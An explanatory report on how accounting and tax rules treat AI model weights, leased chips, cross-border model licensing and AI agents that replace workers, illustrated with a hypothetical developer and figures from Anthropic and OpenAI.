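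The two-year treatment makes the company look best, but it is wrong in this example because each model earns money for only one year. At the end of the third year, the company still records $500 million for the second model, which has stopped earning. An impairment, or the US rule on replacing a hosted model, would force the company to write that off, and its profit would then match the one-year row. The $500 million would be justified if customers kept using the second model for another year.

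Amodei's example leaves out the cost of serving customers, though this may not matter much for Anthropic. Serving customers took less than a third of its first-half compute bill, or under $3 billion, which is less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $100 million model in his example would still bring in over $160 million after serving costs.

It is harder to tell what the $100 million includes. If it covers only the final training run, and final runs take 10 per cent of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the company spent about $1 billion on research computing to get that model. Sales of $200 million would not cover that. Charging every experiment to the next model released would overstate that model's cost, since some experiments also help with later models. But the company can't leave them out of every model's cost, because it has to keep paying for them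 to stay in business.

Whole-company accounts allow a rough check on whether models recover their development costs, by comparing one year's research spending with the next year's gross profit. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. Its gross profit (revenue less cost of revenue) in 2025 was $5.57 billion, about 71 per cent of that spending, before deducting $5.73 billion of sales and marketing costs. OpenAI's 2024 models would have had to keep earning money well into 2026 to cover the research spending.

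Anthropic did much better. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, puts the company's 2025 compute expense at about $7.4 billion, or 160 per cent of revenue. In the first half of 2026, revenue less the estimated cost of serving customers was more than $13 billion. This comparison overstates Anthropic's return somewhat, because it omits staff costs and some of the 2026 revenue came from models trained that year. Still, the margin is wide enough to suggest that Amodei's example describes his own company fairly well, at least in a year of extraordinarily fast sales growth, though it does not describe OpenAI in 2025.

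### How long a model earns money

Whether weights should be given a useful life of one year or two depends on how long customers keep paying for them, and company accounts contain little direct evidence of this. The most useful figure is in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that price cuts introduced with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue. At that pace, prices would fall by about a fifth in a year, but one quarter is weak evidence for a yearly rate, and Anthropic did not separate the price cuts from the discounts.

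The figure probably understates how fast an individual model loses value. When a new version costs less and works better, customers move to it, and the old version loses all of their spending rather than 5 per cent. The developer keeps most of the revenue but now earns it from a different file of weights. Anthropic's total revenue could therefore keep growing rapidly even if each model sold for only a short time.

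A shortage of chips further shortens the useful life of model weights. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", meaning that customers wanted more than it could supply. If a group of chips can earn $1 million a month running an old model or $1.5 million running its replacement, the developer will retire the old model even though customers would still pay far more than the electricity costs. With plenty of spare chips, it would keep both on sale. A developer that sets a two-year life when chips are plentiful may therefore have to shorten it when they run short.

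Old weights can also be useful after customers stop using them. A developer may use them to generate training data for its next model, much as DeepSeek used a stronger model to help train DeepSeek-V3. This would count as a benefit under the accounting rules, but it is hard to measure because no outside customer pays for it.

### Leased chips on the balance sheet

Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. It recorded the expense as capacity became available, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. It is now leasing much more equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. It spreads the cost of this equipment over time, as an oil company does with the cost of a new well.

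US rules distinguish these contracts by who controls the machines. A cloud supplier normally decides which chips do a customer's work and can swap them for others, so the customer receives a service. A lease gives the customer control over particular chips for a fixed period. When a lease of more than a year begins, the customer records the right to use the equipment as an asset and the payments it owes as a liability.

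An AI developer need not own the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which a separate company buys racks of chips with up to $34.5 billion borrowed from investors and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom takes on part of the risk that Anthropic stops paying. The leasing company legally owns the racks, and the lenders can claim them if the loans are not repaid, but Anthropic records its right to use the chips as an asset.

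A lease does not appear on a company's balance sheet until it begins. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not started, which will be added between 2026 and 2028 as the equipment becomes available. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised that the company's capital spending in the first half of the year was only $482 million.

Quillmere paid $60 million to rent chips as a service for its run, and all of it was an expense. If it instead leased chips for five years at $60 million a year, paid at the end of each year, and the appropriate interest rate were 6 per cent, it would record an asset and a debt of about $253 million each. If the lease were close enough to a purchase for the rules to class it as a finance lease, Quillmere would charge about $51 million of amortisation every year and about $15 million of interest in the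 first year. The total charge against profit would fall from about $66 million in the first year to about $54 million in the fifth, as the interest shrank.

Quillmere's operating profit excludes interest, so it is about $9 million a year higher than it would be with the cloud contract, even though the cash payments are the same. Other leases spread the $60 million evenly and do not raise operating profit in this way.

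This could distort the compute efficiency figure that Anthropic gives investors, which is its revenue divided by its compute costs. The figure fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. If finance leases replace cloud contracts, and Anthropic reports the interest outside its compute costs, the figure will rise even if the chips do no more work.

Quillmere's balance sheet includes the chips it leases but not the weights it makes on them. Under the lease rules, the test is whether the customer controls the equipment, which a contract can settle on the first day. The customer doesn't have to show that anything made with the equipment will sell. Weights have to pass the tests for internally made intangibles, which depend on the likely success of a product that doesn't exist yet. The chips can also do other work if a training run fails, whereas half-trained weights may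 be worthless. During the training run, Quillmere includes the amortisation of the chips in its research expense.

### Reporting by token or by model

Strauss and O'Reilly want the US securities regulator to require more disclosure from AI developers. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them or earns through each. It also doesn't report how many tokens it processes for customers, or its revenue and cost per token. Oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average price and average production cost under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly propose that AI developers do the same, starting with a shared definition of a token.

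That would make it much easier to see whether serving customers is profitable. It would do less for anyone valuing weights, because a company could report falling costs per token while spending ever more on models that last a few months. Investors would also need figures for each model, such as the cost of the final training run, the release date and quarterly revenue until the developer retires it. Three or four years of such figures from several companies would show whether models reliably pay back their cost, which is much of what accountants are unsure about when they refuse to capitalise a training run.

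Developers would probably resist such disclosure, since rivals would learn what a good model costs to make and how quickly its customers leave. Even with disclosure, some of the largest developers would be hard to compare. Google trains its Gemini models in a company whose research spending also covers search, phones and self-driving cars, so it would have to decide how much of that spending to attribute to Gemini.

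## How tax codes treat making, buying and selling a model

A company pays income tax on its revenue less the costs it may deduct, and the tax rules on when it may deduct them differ from the accounting rules. The US federal rate is 21 per cent, so a $100 million deduction saves a profitable company $21 million. The company usually gets the whole saving eventually, but some rules make it wait much longer than others. A developer that trains a model in the United States can now deduct the cost immediately, while a company that buys the same weights may need 15 years to deduct their price.

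### Training at home and abroad

In July 2025, Congress added section 174A to the Internal Revenue Code. It lets a company deduct domestic research spending in the year it incurs the cost, and it treats all spending on software development as research. A developer therefore hardly needs to decide whether weights are software. Even if they aren't, a large training run probably still counts as research, because tax regulations define research as work meant to remove uncertainty about how to make or improve a product. The same uncertainty keeps the cost of the run off the balance sheet.

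The rule returns to older practice. Tax Notes' *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After OBBBA* (2025) explains that companies could deduct research costs immediately from 1954 until 2022, when they had to start spreading domestic research costs over five years. Under the version of the U.S. Code's *Amortization of research and experimental expenditures* then in force, the five years started at the midpoint of the tax year, so a company could deduct only 10 per cent of those costs in the first year.

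If Quillmere had trained its model in 2023, taken in $60 million and had no other costs, it would have spent $40 million more than it received but owed $10.5 million in tax on a taxable profit of $50 million. The 2025 law ended this treatment for new domestic spending and lets companies deduct the rest of their 2022 to 2024 costs faster.

Section 174 of the U.S. tax code still requires companies to deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years, starting at the midpoint of the year in which they incur it. Before 2025, a company had to keep amortising research costs after it sold, retired or abandoned what the research had produced (EY, 2025), and Congress kept that rule for foreign research. A developer that trains a model abroad and retires it after 18 months will keep deducting the cost for more than 13 years afterwards.

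The statute defines foreign research as research conducted outside the United States and its territories. That definition is easy to apply to a laboratory, but it is less clear where the research happens if engineers in California train a model on rented chips in Norway.

A company may also amortise domestic research over 60 months or more, starting in the month it first benefits from the work. This can suit a developer that is losing money. Deducting everything at once adds to the tax loss it carries forward, which can offset only 80 per cent of taxable income in later years. Amortisation deductions don't have that limit. Under the statute, the company must keep to its choice unless the tax authority, the IRS, agrees to a change. The accountants' institute AICPA (2026) has asked the IRS to confirm that companies can choose project by project, which would let a developer deduct one training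 run and amortise another.

### Owning or renting the chips

Section 168(k) lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year it starts using them. The 2025 law made this permanent, according to Leddy's *R&E Provisions in the New Tax Act*. Equipment used mainly outside the United States does not qualify.

When a developer uses its own chips for research, section 174A treats their depreciation as a research cost. This now makes no difference for domestic training, because the developer can deduct both equipment and research costs immediately. The equipment rules let a developer write off the whole cost of a chip in its first year in 2022, at least 80 per cent in 2023 and at least 60 per cent in 2024, but the research rules then spread that write-off over five years. A developer that trains abroad on its own chips must still spread the write-off over 15 years.

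If Quillmere rents its chips, it deducts the rent as research spending and the chips' owner gets the write-off. Renting and owning may also differ for the research credit, which reduces the tax bill itself. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains that a company claiming the credit must either reduce its research deduction by the same amount or accept a smaller credit. Rented computing may not earn the credit if the customer is the main user of the computer. An opinion piece, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, argues that this test suits a single identifiable machine but not capacity inside a cloud company's data centre. Developers often want dedicated capacity for security reasons, which makes them look like the main user.

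### Buying weights

A company that buys software separately from a business can deduct the price over 36 months under section 167(f). Section 168(k) also covers this kind of software and usually lets the company deduct the whole price in the first year. If the company buys the software along with a business, it normally has to deduct the price over 15 years under section 197.

These rules apply to weights only if weights count as software, and the definition does not settle whether they do. Section 197 of the U.S. Code (2023) defines software as a program designed to make a computer perform a desired function. It excludes a "data base or similar item" unless the item is in the public domain and incidental to the software's operation. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they resemble a database. They are not incidental, since the program does nothing useful without them, and most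 are not in the public domain.

The weights determine almost everything the computer does when someone runs the model, and the code that loads them is short by comparison. A buyer who pays $100 million for a model is paying for what it does, not for facts to look up. Treating the weights as software rather than a database therefore seems the better reading, particularly if they are sold together with the code, but the IRS could reasonably disagree.

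If weights aren't software, the buyer is worse off even when it buys only the weights. Section 197 covers formulas, processes, know-how and information bases. It excludes patents, copyrights, films and books that a company buys separately, but not know-how or formulas, so the buyer would have to spread the price over 15 years. This would not affect Quillmere, because section 197 generally excludes intangibles that a company creates itself.

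A buyer can avoid much of this by licensing the weights for a yearly fee, which it can normally deduct each year, or by paying for hosted access, which is an ordinary business expense.

The table shows the first-year result of spending $100 million by each route. It assumes that the tax year is the calendar year, that there is enough profit to use the deduction, and that Quillmere or the buyer starts using what it has bought or selling what it has made on 1 July. It treats the whole cost of training as research, though Quillmere might have to spread the cost of its licensed data over the three years of the licence.

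| Route | When the company deducts the cost | First-year deduction ($ million) | First-year tax saving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in the US, from 2025 | At once | 100 | 21 |
| The same, choosing to amortise | 60 months from July | 10 | 2.1 |
| Train in the US, 2022 to 2024 | Five years from the midpoint | 10 | 2.1 |
| Train abroad | 15 years from the midpoint | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Buy chips for use in the US | At once | 100 | 21 |
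| The same, without section 168(k) | Five-year schedule, with a half-year's share first | 20 | 4.2 |
| Buy weights alone, if they are software | At once | 100 | 21 |
| The same, without section 168(k) | 36 months from July | 16.7 | 3.5 |
| Buy weights alone, if they are not software | 15 years from July | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Buy weights with a business | 15 years from July | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Pay for hosted access | At once | 100 | 21 |

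Every route saves $21 million in total if the tax rate stays the same, but slower routes delay the savings. If Quillmere discounts future savings at 8 per cent a year, the 15-year schedule is worth about $12.5 million today and the five-year schedule about $17.4 million.

Suppose the larger company that valued Quillmere's weights at $250 million buys Quillmere's assets. Each year it can deduct about $16.7 million for the weights, saving $3.5 million in tax. If it buys Quillmere's shares instead, it normally gets no deduction for the weights, because it owns the shares rather than the weights themselves and Quillmere has already deducted the cost of training. Its published accounts would record the weights at $250 million either way.

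A buyer of assets can't deduct a loss on the weights when they become obsolete if it still holds other intangibles from the same purchase. It has to add the remaining cost to those and keep amortising. The 15-year period was a compromise for assets like customer lists and goodwill, whose lives are hard to measure, but it fits weights badly. Bloomberg Tax's *Modernization Is Needed for §197 Intangible Asset Amortization* argues more broadly that tax law treats bought intangibles less favourably than equipment that plays a similar role.

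Section 197 has a narrow exception for software that is readily available to the public under a non-exclusive licence and has not been substantially modified. When a business that runs unmodified open weights is sold, the weights could fall outside section 197 if they count as software.

Companies with average profits above $1 billion must also pay tax of at least 15 per cent of the profit in their published accounts, with adjustments. Thomson Reuters' *How the Latest CAMT Guidance Impacts the R&E Deduction* reports that the IRS now lets them subtract tax amortisation of older domestic research from that profit.

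### Selling weights

A seller's tax depends on whether it sold the weights or licensed them. In *Rollman v. Commissioner* (1957), a federal appeals court treated payments for a manufacturing process as royalties because the owner kept control of the process and withheld the right to sublicense it. A developer that hands over a copy of its weights but keeps using them to serve its own customers has probably granted a licence too, so its payments would be royalties, which are taxed as ordinary income. To make a sale, it would have to give up substantially all its rights, including the use of its own copy.

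Gain from a real sale may be a capital gain, on which individuals usually pay less tax. Section 1221(a)(3) lists property that cannot be a capital asset for the person whose personal efforts created it. In 2017 Congress added patents, inventions, models, designs and secret formulas or processes to the list. "Model" in this list means something like a prototype, but weights that a developer keeps confidential could well be a secret formula or process.

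An engineer who trains a small model alone and sells it for $1 million would then pay up to 37 per cent, or $370,000, instead of $200,000 at the top capital gains rate of 20 per cent. The 2017 change probably doesn't apply to Quillmere, since a corporation has no personal efforts in the usual sense. It would also matter less to Quillmere, because corporations pay 21 per cent on both ordinary income and capital gains. For a corporation, the main difference between the two is that capital losses can offset only capital gains.

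### Supplying a model across borders

When a customer in another country pays for a model, that country usually taxes the payment only if it is a royalty or if the developer has a fixed base there. Many tax treaties let the customer's country take a percentage of royalties, which the customer withholds from the payment. Which country gets the tax therefore depends on whether the customer is paying for a service or for the use of intellectual property.

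Final US regulations in the Federal Register (2025) classify hosted access as a service, along with every other "cloud transaction", meaning on-demand access over a network to computers, digital content or similar resources. The Treasury looked for a cloud transaction that should count as a lease and could not identify one. These rules don't depend on copyright, because the customer never receives the content.

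The rules are much less clear when a developer hands over the weights file. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification of, and source of gross income from, digital content transactions* covers computer programs and other digital material only if copyright protects them, or would if it hadn't expired or the creator hadn't dedicated the work to the public domain. Copyright may well not protect weights, because training sets their values, not a person.

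Some commenters, including a group of New York tax lawyers called the NYSBA Tax Section, argued that copyright status should not affect how tax law classifies digital material. The Treasury replied that its categories depend on which copyright rights the customer gets. Someone who receives uncopyrightable material may be free to copy and distribute it, so the rules would treat an ordinary delivery as a grant of copyright rights. The Treasury left open the possibility of separate guidance later.

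In *No Need to Reboot*, Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), tax specialists at KPMG, examine the tax consequences for a developer that gives its model to a cloud company, which then sells access. They assume that copyright covers the model's code but not its weights. A database that is only incidental to a program counts as part of it, but they doubt that this rule covers weights, which they call the brain of the model.

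The US rules classify a mixed transaction by the main benefit the customer gets. If the main benefit is the code, Plowgian and colleagues expect the payment to be rent for a copy of a program. If it is the weights, general tax principles apply and the payment is probably a royalty. They find it artificial to treat a model differently from other software. That criticism is hard to answer because the code and the weights are useless without each other.

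The Treasury's explanation casts some doubt on the rent answer. In it, the Treasury says that a right to use digital content to provide a cloud service to others will generally be a copyright right, namely a right to perform or display the work publicly. Payment for a copyright right that the owner keeps is a royalty. The choice between rent and royalties matters little for US tax, since both have their source where the customer uses the property. Income from services has its source where the provider does the work.

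Other countries often start from the model tax treaty of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The treaty defines royalties to include payments for a "secret formula or process" and for information about industrial, commercial or scientific experience. Confidential weights could fit either description. Plowgian and colleagues set out the counterargument that the cloud company runs the file without learning anything from it. The company can't read a formula out of hundreds of billions of numbers, so it is using a tool, not acquiring know-how. Permission to fine-tune the model for customers makes a royalty more likely, because the cloud company can then make new versions.

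Suppose Quillmere licenses its weights to a foreign cloud company for $50 million a year, under a treaty that allows a 10 per cent tax on royalties. The foreign government collects $5 million if the whole payment is a royalty and nothing if it is all business profit. The OECD's guidance, unlike the US rules, generally splits mixed contracts into parts, so the government might collect an amount in between.

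Some governments already argue that payments for hosted AI are royalties too. Plowgian and colleagues think this is unfounded, since the customer gets only the output. But if Quillmere serves a foreign customer from servers in Virginia, the US treats the income as earned in the US and may give Quillmere no credit for foreign tax on it, so the same income could be taxed twice. PwC's *Key highlights of final and proposed cloud transactions regs* describes the regulations on the source of cloud income that the Treasury proposed alongside the final rules.

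### Britain and patent boxes

British companies that buy weights can generally deduct the amortisation shown in their accounts. A company that expects the weights to last two years deducts the price over two years, which is much closer to the life of a model than the 15 years used in the US. It can instead choose to deduct a fixed 4 per cent a year, but few buyers would want to.

A British developer can deduct the running costs of its research as it incurs them, even if its accounts capitalise some of them. It can also claim a credit worth 20 per cent of qualifying spending, which has included cloud computing and data since 2023. The credit is taxable, so at the main corporation tax rate of 25 per cent it is worth 15 per cent of that spending after tax. If all of a £100 million training run qualified, the developer would save £25 million through the deduction and £15 million through the credit.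 Some costs would not qualify, especially for research that the company contracts out abroad.

Several European countries also tax income from certain intellectual property at a reduced rate, through schemes called patent boxes. Britain's rate is 10 per cent, but it applies to profits from patents, so a developer would need a patent on something in the product, such as a training method or a way of running the model efficiently. Ireland's scheme also covers computer programs protected by copyright. An Irish developer would have to argue that the weights are part of its program, or that much of its income comes from the code.

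Under an international standard agreed in 2015, patent boxes must tie their lower tax rate to research that the company did itself. A company that buys a finished model and adds a little fine-tuning should therefore get little benefit.

### Moving ownership to low-tax countries

A developer can move ownership of a model's weights to a low-tax country by signing a contract and, unlike a company that moves a factory, can keep using them at home. Suppose Quillmere sets up an Irish subsidiary and sells it the rights to the model outside the United States. Foreign customers then pay the subsidiary. The subsidiary pays other companies in the group for engineering and data centres, usually at cost plus a small margin, and keeps the remaining profit, which Ireland taxes.

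The margin for data centres is small because the people who run them do mostly routine work. Plowgian and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that a large data centre creates more than 50 ongoing jobs, such as maintenance and facility management. They report that tax authorities are already questioning how little profit companies allocate to data centres, and they expect more disputes.

When a company transfers model weights to a foreign subsidiary, tax authorities require the subsidiary to pay what an unrelated buyer would. US law defines intangible property to include formulas, know-how and any other item whose value doesn't come from physical property or a person's services, so it covers weights whether or not copyright does. Setting the price is much harder. In 2005 Amazon transferred rights to its European website technology to a Luxembourg subsidiary for about $255 million, and the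 IRS argued that the price should have been about $3.5 billion. The US Tax Court largely sided with Amazon in 2017, rejecting the IRS's valuation because it assumed the technology would earn money indefinitely.

The IRS has tightened the rules since the Amazon transfer and can adjust a price later if the income turns out much higher than expected. But model weights are harder to price. A developer can transfer the rights before a training run finishes, when nobody knows how good the model will be, and can truthfully say that the model will be obsolete within two years. The subsidiary would use both points to argue for a low price. If the subsidiary also shares the cost of future models, it can own foreign rights in them from the start, though Quillmere then loses the US deduction for the subsidiary's share.

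US companies now gain less from moving a model's rights abroad. If Quillmere earns $100 million from foreign customers, it would owe $21 million at the full US rate and $15 million in Ireland, which applies a 15 per cent minimum to large groups. But the US now taxes much of the income that companies earn by serving foreign customers from home at about 14 per cent, so Quillmere might owe only $14 million without moving anything. The US also taxes most income of American companies' foreign subsidiaries at about 12.6 per cent, even if the subsidiary is in a country with no tax. Moving the rights to such a country would therefore save Quillmere perhaps another $1.4 million, before legal fees and the tax on selling the rights.

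### Where to train, and whether to build, buy or host

A profitable US developer has a strong tax reason to train its models in the US. Having to spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years costs it about $8.5 million for every $100 million it spends, at an 8 per cent discount rate. Cottier and colleagues put energy at 2 to 6 per cent of development cost, so even free electricity abroad would not make up for this, though faster access to power and chips might. Spreading the deductions costs less for a developer that expects no taxable profit for years, because it could not use an immediate deduction anyway.

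A company can deduct its spending more or less immediately whether it builds a model domestically, licenses weights for a yearly fee or pays by the token. Tax therefore doesn't greatly favour any of these options, and the company can choose on cost, quality and control. Foreign suppliers are an exception, because a royalty paid to them may be subject to withholding tax when a service fee would not be. Under full immediate deduction, an investment that earns only an ordinary return in effect bears no tax.

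Buying a business for its weights is the expensive option, since the buyer must spread the deductions over 15 years, while the weights may last only two. The buyer therefore has a reason to license the weights and train a successor itself, because it can deduct the cost of the successor at once. If it buys weights outright, it will want the contract to describe code and weights as a single program and to keep the purchase separate from the purchase of any business. The IRS does not have to accept either treatment. Estimating how much companies change their plans in response to such incentives requires evidence from earlier tax changes.

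## How tax and accounting rules treat AI agents that do workers' tasks

US companies can deduct both wages and fees for hosted AI more or less immediately, so income tax deductions give them little reason to prefer an agent to an employee. Payroll taxes do give them a reason, because they apply to wages but not to an agent's work. Employer and employee each pay 6.2 per cent of wages for Social Security, up to a wage limit of $184,500 in 2026, and 1.45 per cent for Medicare.

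### From wages to a service fee

Suppose the insurer replaces a claims clerk who earns $60,000 a year with a Quillmere agent that costs $30,000 a year in token fees. The insurer stops paying the wages and its $4,590 share of payroll tax. The clerk stops paying another $4,590 in payroll tax and, if single with no other income, about $5,000 in federal income tax. The government loses about $14,200 a year in tax revenue until the clerk finds another job.

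The government recovers some of the lost revenue. The insurer's costs fall by $34,590, and if it keeps the saving as profit, it owes about $7,300 more in corporation tax. If the agent cost almost nothing, the extra corporation tax would be about $13,600, nearly enough to replace the lost revenue. But if competition forces the insurer to cut its premiums, most of the gain goes to customers and the government collects little of it. Quillmere owes tax on the fee only if it has taxable profit, and a developer that deducts its training costs immediately may not have any for years.

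Replacing the clerk with a self-employed person would have a different effect, because self-employed people generally pay both halves of the payroll tax themselves.

If the insurer sorts expenses by purpose, it normally records the agent's fee on the same line as the clerk's wages. The switch from clerk to agent should be easier to see in financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, when listed US companies must disclose how much of each main expense line is employee pay.

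### Coding agents in software projects

Accounting classifies the costs of employees and AI agents differently when they build software. The costs that a company may capitalise under ASC 350-40, the US rule on internal-use software, include payroll for employees, to the extent that they work directly on the project, and the direct cost of outside materials and services. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, published in August 2026, puts coding agent fees in the second group.

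Under Deloitte's analysis, a company can capitalise a fee only if it can show that it paid for an outside service used in developing the software and can trace the cost directly to a specific project. The agent must have been doing qualifying work, such as writing and testing code for an approved function, while the project was eligible. Research into options, maintenance and staff training don't qualify.

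The form of pricing does not determine whether a company can capitalise the cost of an AI agent. It can capitalise a fixed six-month subscription bought for one project if only that project's team uses it, for qualifying work. It must expense a subscription that the whole company uses, even if engineers use it mostly for new software. Dividing the fee among projects by headcount or hours does not make it a direct cost.

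Token fees are easier to trace, but a token count shows only how much computing an agent used. The company also needs records of what the agent was doing, and might get them by matching the vendor's logs to its own development tickets. In one of Deloitte's examples, an engineer has an agent write code for a new project and then investigate a fault in an old application, all in one session. The company can capitalise the cost of the new code if its records separate the two tasks. Otherwise, it must expense the whole session. The accounting firm Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) similarly advises expensing all computing costs if a company can't track them reliably by project.

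The accounting for a prepayment depends on whether the company expects to use all it has bought. In another example, a company pays $1 million for a million credits that it expects to use in full. In one month it uses 200,000 on a qualifying project and 150,000 on maintenance and general research. It capitalises $200,000, expenses $150,000 and keeps $650,000 on its books as a prepayment. A second company pays $1 million for up to 5 billion tokens but expects to use only 600 million. Deloitte treats this as a fixed fee for access, so the company expenses the fee even if it logs exactly which project used each token.

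Under Deloitte's reading of ASC 350-40, a company cannot capitalise part of a shared fixed fee for an AI agent, which seems inconsistent with the treatment of employees. A salary is also a fixed cost, since an engineer on $100,000 costs the same whether she spends 40 or 70 per cent of her time on a project. Yet the company can capitalise the share that matches her hours, which it often knows only from timesheets, while its records of an agent's work may be better. Deloitte's reading follows the text of the standard, which lists employees' time but not software that does similar work. A company that wants to keep capitalising as it moves from engineers to agents therefore has a reason to pay for agents by the token.

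### The research credit

Section 41 of the tax code gives companies a credit for research in the United States, on top of the deduction. Under the simpler of its two methods, the credit is 14 per cent of this year's qualifying spending above half the average for the previous three years, according to PRIA's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, which reproduces the statute. Four kinds of spending qualify, subject to the conditions in the regulation in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*.

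| Spending | Share that counts | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The part for time spent on research, or all of it if that part is at least 80 per cent | The employee does the research, or directly supervises or supports it |
| Supplies | All | Tangible property that the company does not depreciate |
| Computer rental | All | Someone else owns and runs the computer elsewhere, and the company is not its main user |
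| Contract research | 65 per cent | The contract comes first, and the company has rights to the results and pays even if the work fails |

Tokens can't count as supplies for the R&D credit because they aren't tangible. The advisory firm Aprio, in *AI Spend and the R&D Credit* (2026), considers computer rental the best fit for token fees and contract research the fallback for agents that do development in place of staff. It treats a flat-fee coding assistant as a software licence, which generally earns no credit. Chips that a company owns don't count either, so it gets no credit for the computing when it runs open weights on them.

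These are an adviser's opinions, and Aprio acknowledges that the IRS has issued no guidance on AI costs. The rental conditions date from 1989, when companies bought time on mainframes. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* notes that neither the statute nor the regulation defines "computer" for the credit, and that a cloud customer may not know which machines did its work. The Treasury's 2025 rules class hosted access as a service, which does not fit easily with a "right to use computers", although those rules serve a different purpose.

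In its rules on contract research, the regulation gives the example of a company that hires a temporary secretary for $400 to type laboratory reports. The company can count $260 of that as research expense, but it could count an employee's full wages for the same typing. An agent working for a fee looks a lot like the secretary, with its developer as the temp agency. But a developer that charges only for successful results is selling a result, and the regulation excludes such payments.

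The regulation also appears to require an employee, or someone in a similar role, to use the rented computer in research work. A company would probably meet that condition if an engineer directed the agent, but might not if it left agents to do research with nobody directing them.

### An engineer and an agent on the same project

Suppose the insurer is building an app for policyholders to file claims. Shrimanker's *Does Vibe Coding qualify for the R&D Tax Credit?* explains that back-office software has to pass a stricter test for the credit, but software that outsiders use generally does not. Over a year, the work is 70 per cent writing and testing code, 10 per cent trying out alternative designs and 20 per cent maintaining an older system. It would cost $100,000 in wages for an engineer or $100,000 in fees for an agent.

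The table assumes that the coding qualifies for capitalisation and that both the coding and the design trials count as research for tax. It also assumes that the insurer's other research spending already exceeds the base, so the credit is 14 per cent of the qualifying spending.

| | Engineer | Agent paid by the token | Agent on a shared flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the insurer | $107,650 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
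| Payroll tax, both halves | $15,300 | None | None |
| Capitalised in the accounts | About $75,400 | $70,000, with good records | None |
| Counted for the research credit | $100,000 | $80,000 as rental, or $52,000 as contract research | Probably none |
| Credit this year | $14,000 | $11,200 or $7,280 | Probably none |

The engineer spends exactly 80 per cent of her time on research, so all her wages count, including pay for maintenance. There is no equivalent rule for agents.

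Each extra dollar of research spending also raises the base for the next three years, which reduces later credits by about 7 cents. The engineer's credit is therefore worth about $7,000 over time, close to the $7,650 of payroll tax that the insurer saves by using an agent. If the agent's fee earns no credit, the lost credit roughly cancels out the payroll tax saving. If the fee counts as computer rental, the insurer loses only about $1,400 of credit and keeps most of the saving. The claims clerk does no research, so no credit offsets the payroll tax on the clerk.

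In many companies an engineer will direct several agents, and both her wages and the token fees can then count. Aprio suggests that logs of her instructions to the agents would also help prove her own research hours.

### Proposals to tax agents

The press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the current rules as a tax break for automating jobs. For agents bought as a service, that is a fair description of payroll tax, which employers pay on wages but not on fees. The deduction doesn't favor automation, because it is the same for fees and wages.

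Some proposals to change this resemble a tax on labour more closely than others. The Swiss tax lawyer Xavier Oberson has suggested taxing companies on an imputed salary, meaning what they would have paid a person for the robot's work. US politicians have mostly proposed taxing AI companies' sales, data centres or shares instead. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) and *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describe most of the US proposals below, none of which has become law.

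| Author | What it would tax or change | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar and colleagues | Token value or AI revenue, whichever yields more | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | House bill, August 2026 |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Stock of the largest AI companies | 50%, once | Senate bill, June 2026 |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Receipts of data-centre operators; also ends their immediate write-off | Low single digits | White paper, August 2026 |
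| Sen. Mark Warner | Ends the immediate write-off for AI data centres | No new tax | Senate bill, July 2026 |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by data centres over 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | House bill, August 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Revenue from use of models | 3% | Suggestion |
| Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo | Token use | 10% | Said his company would pay it |
| Bill Gates | Tokens and robots | None given | Suggestion |

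Casar's bill is the most detailed attempt to tax AI as a substitute for labour. According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill's opening tax rates would apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is 5 per cent or less. The revenue would pay for public jobs in areas such as child care and housing. The House referred the bill to two committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

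At those rates, the tax on the $30,000 fee for the insurer's claims agent would be $900, about a tenth of the payroll tax on the clerk. If the agent's price fell to $3,000, the tax would fall to $90, even though the insurer would have more reason to replace clerks. Taxing an imputed salary would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which human job the agent was doing. The tax on token value exceeds the tax on revenue only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what customers pay, as they are with a free chatbot.

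The tax would probably raise substantial revenue even if AI doesn't replace many workers, because it depends on AI sales and unemployment affects only the rate. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue counted, the company would owe about $510 million for that quarter, despite its operating loss. Serena Booth, a computer scientist quoted in the press release, argues instead that the tax would raise little unless AI replaces many workers.

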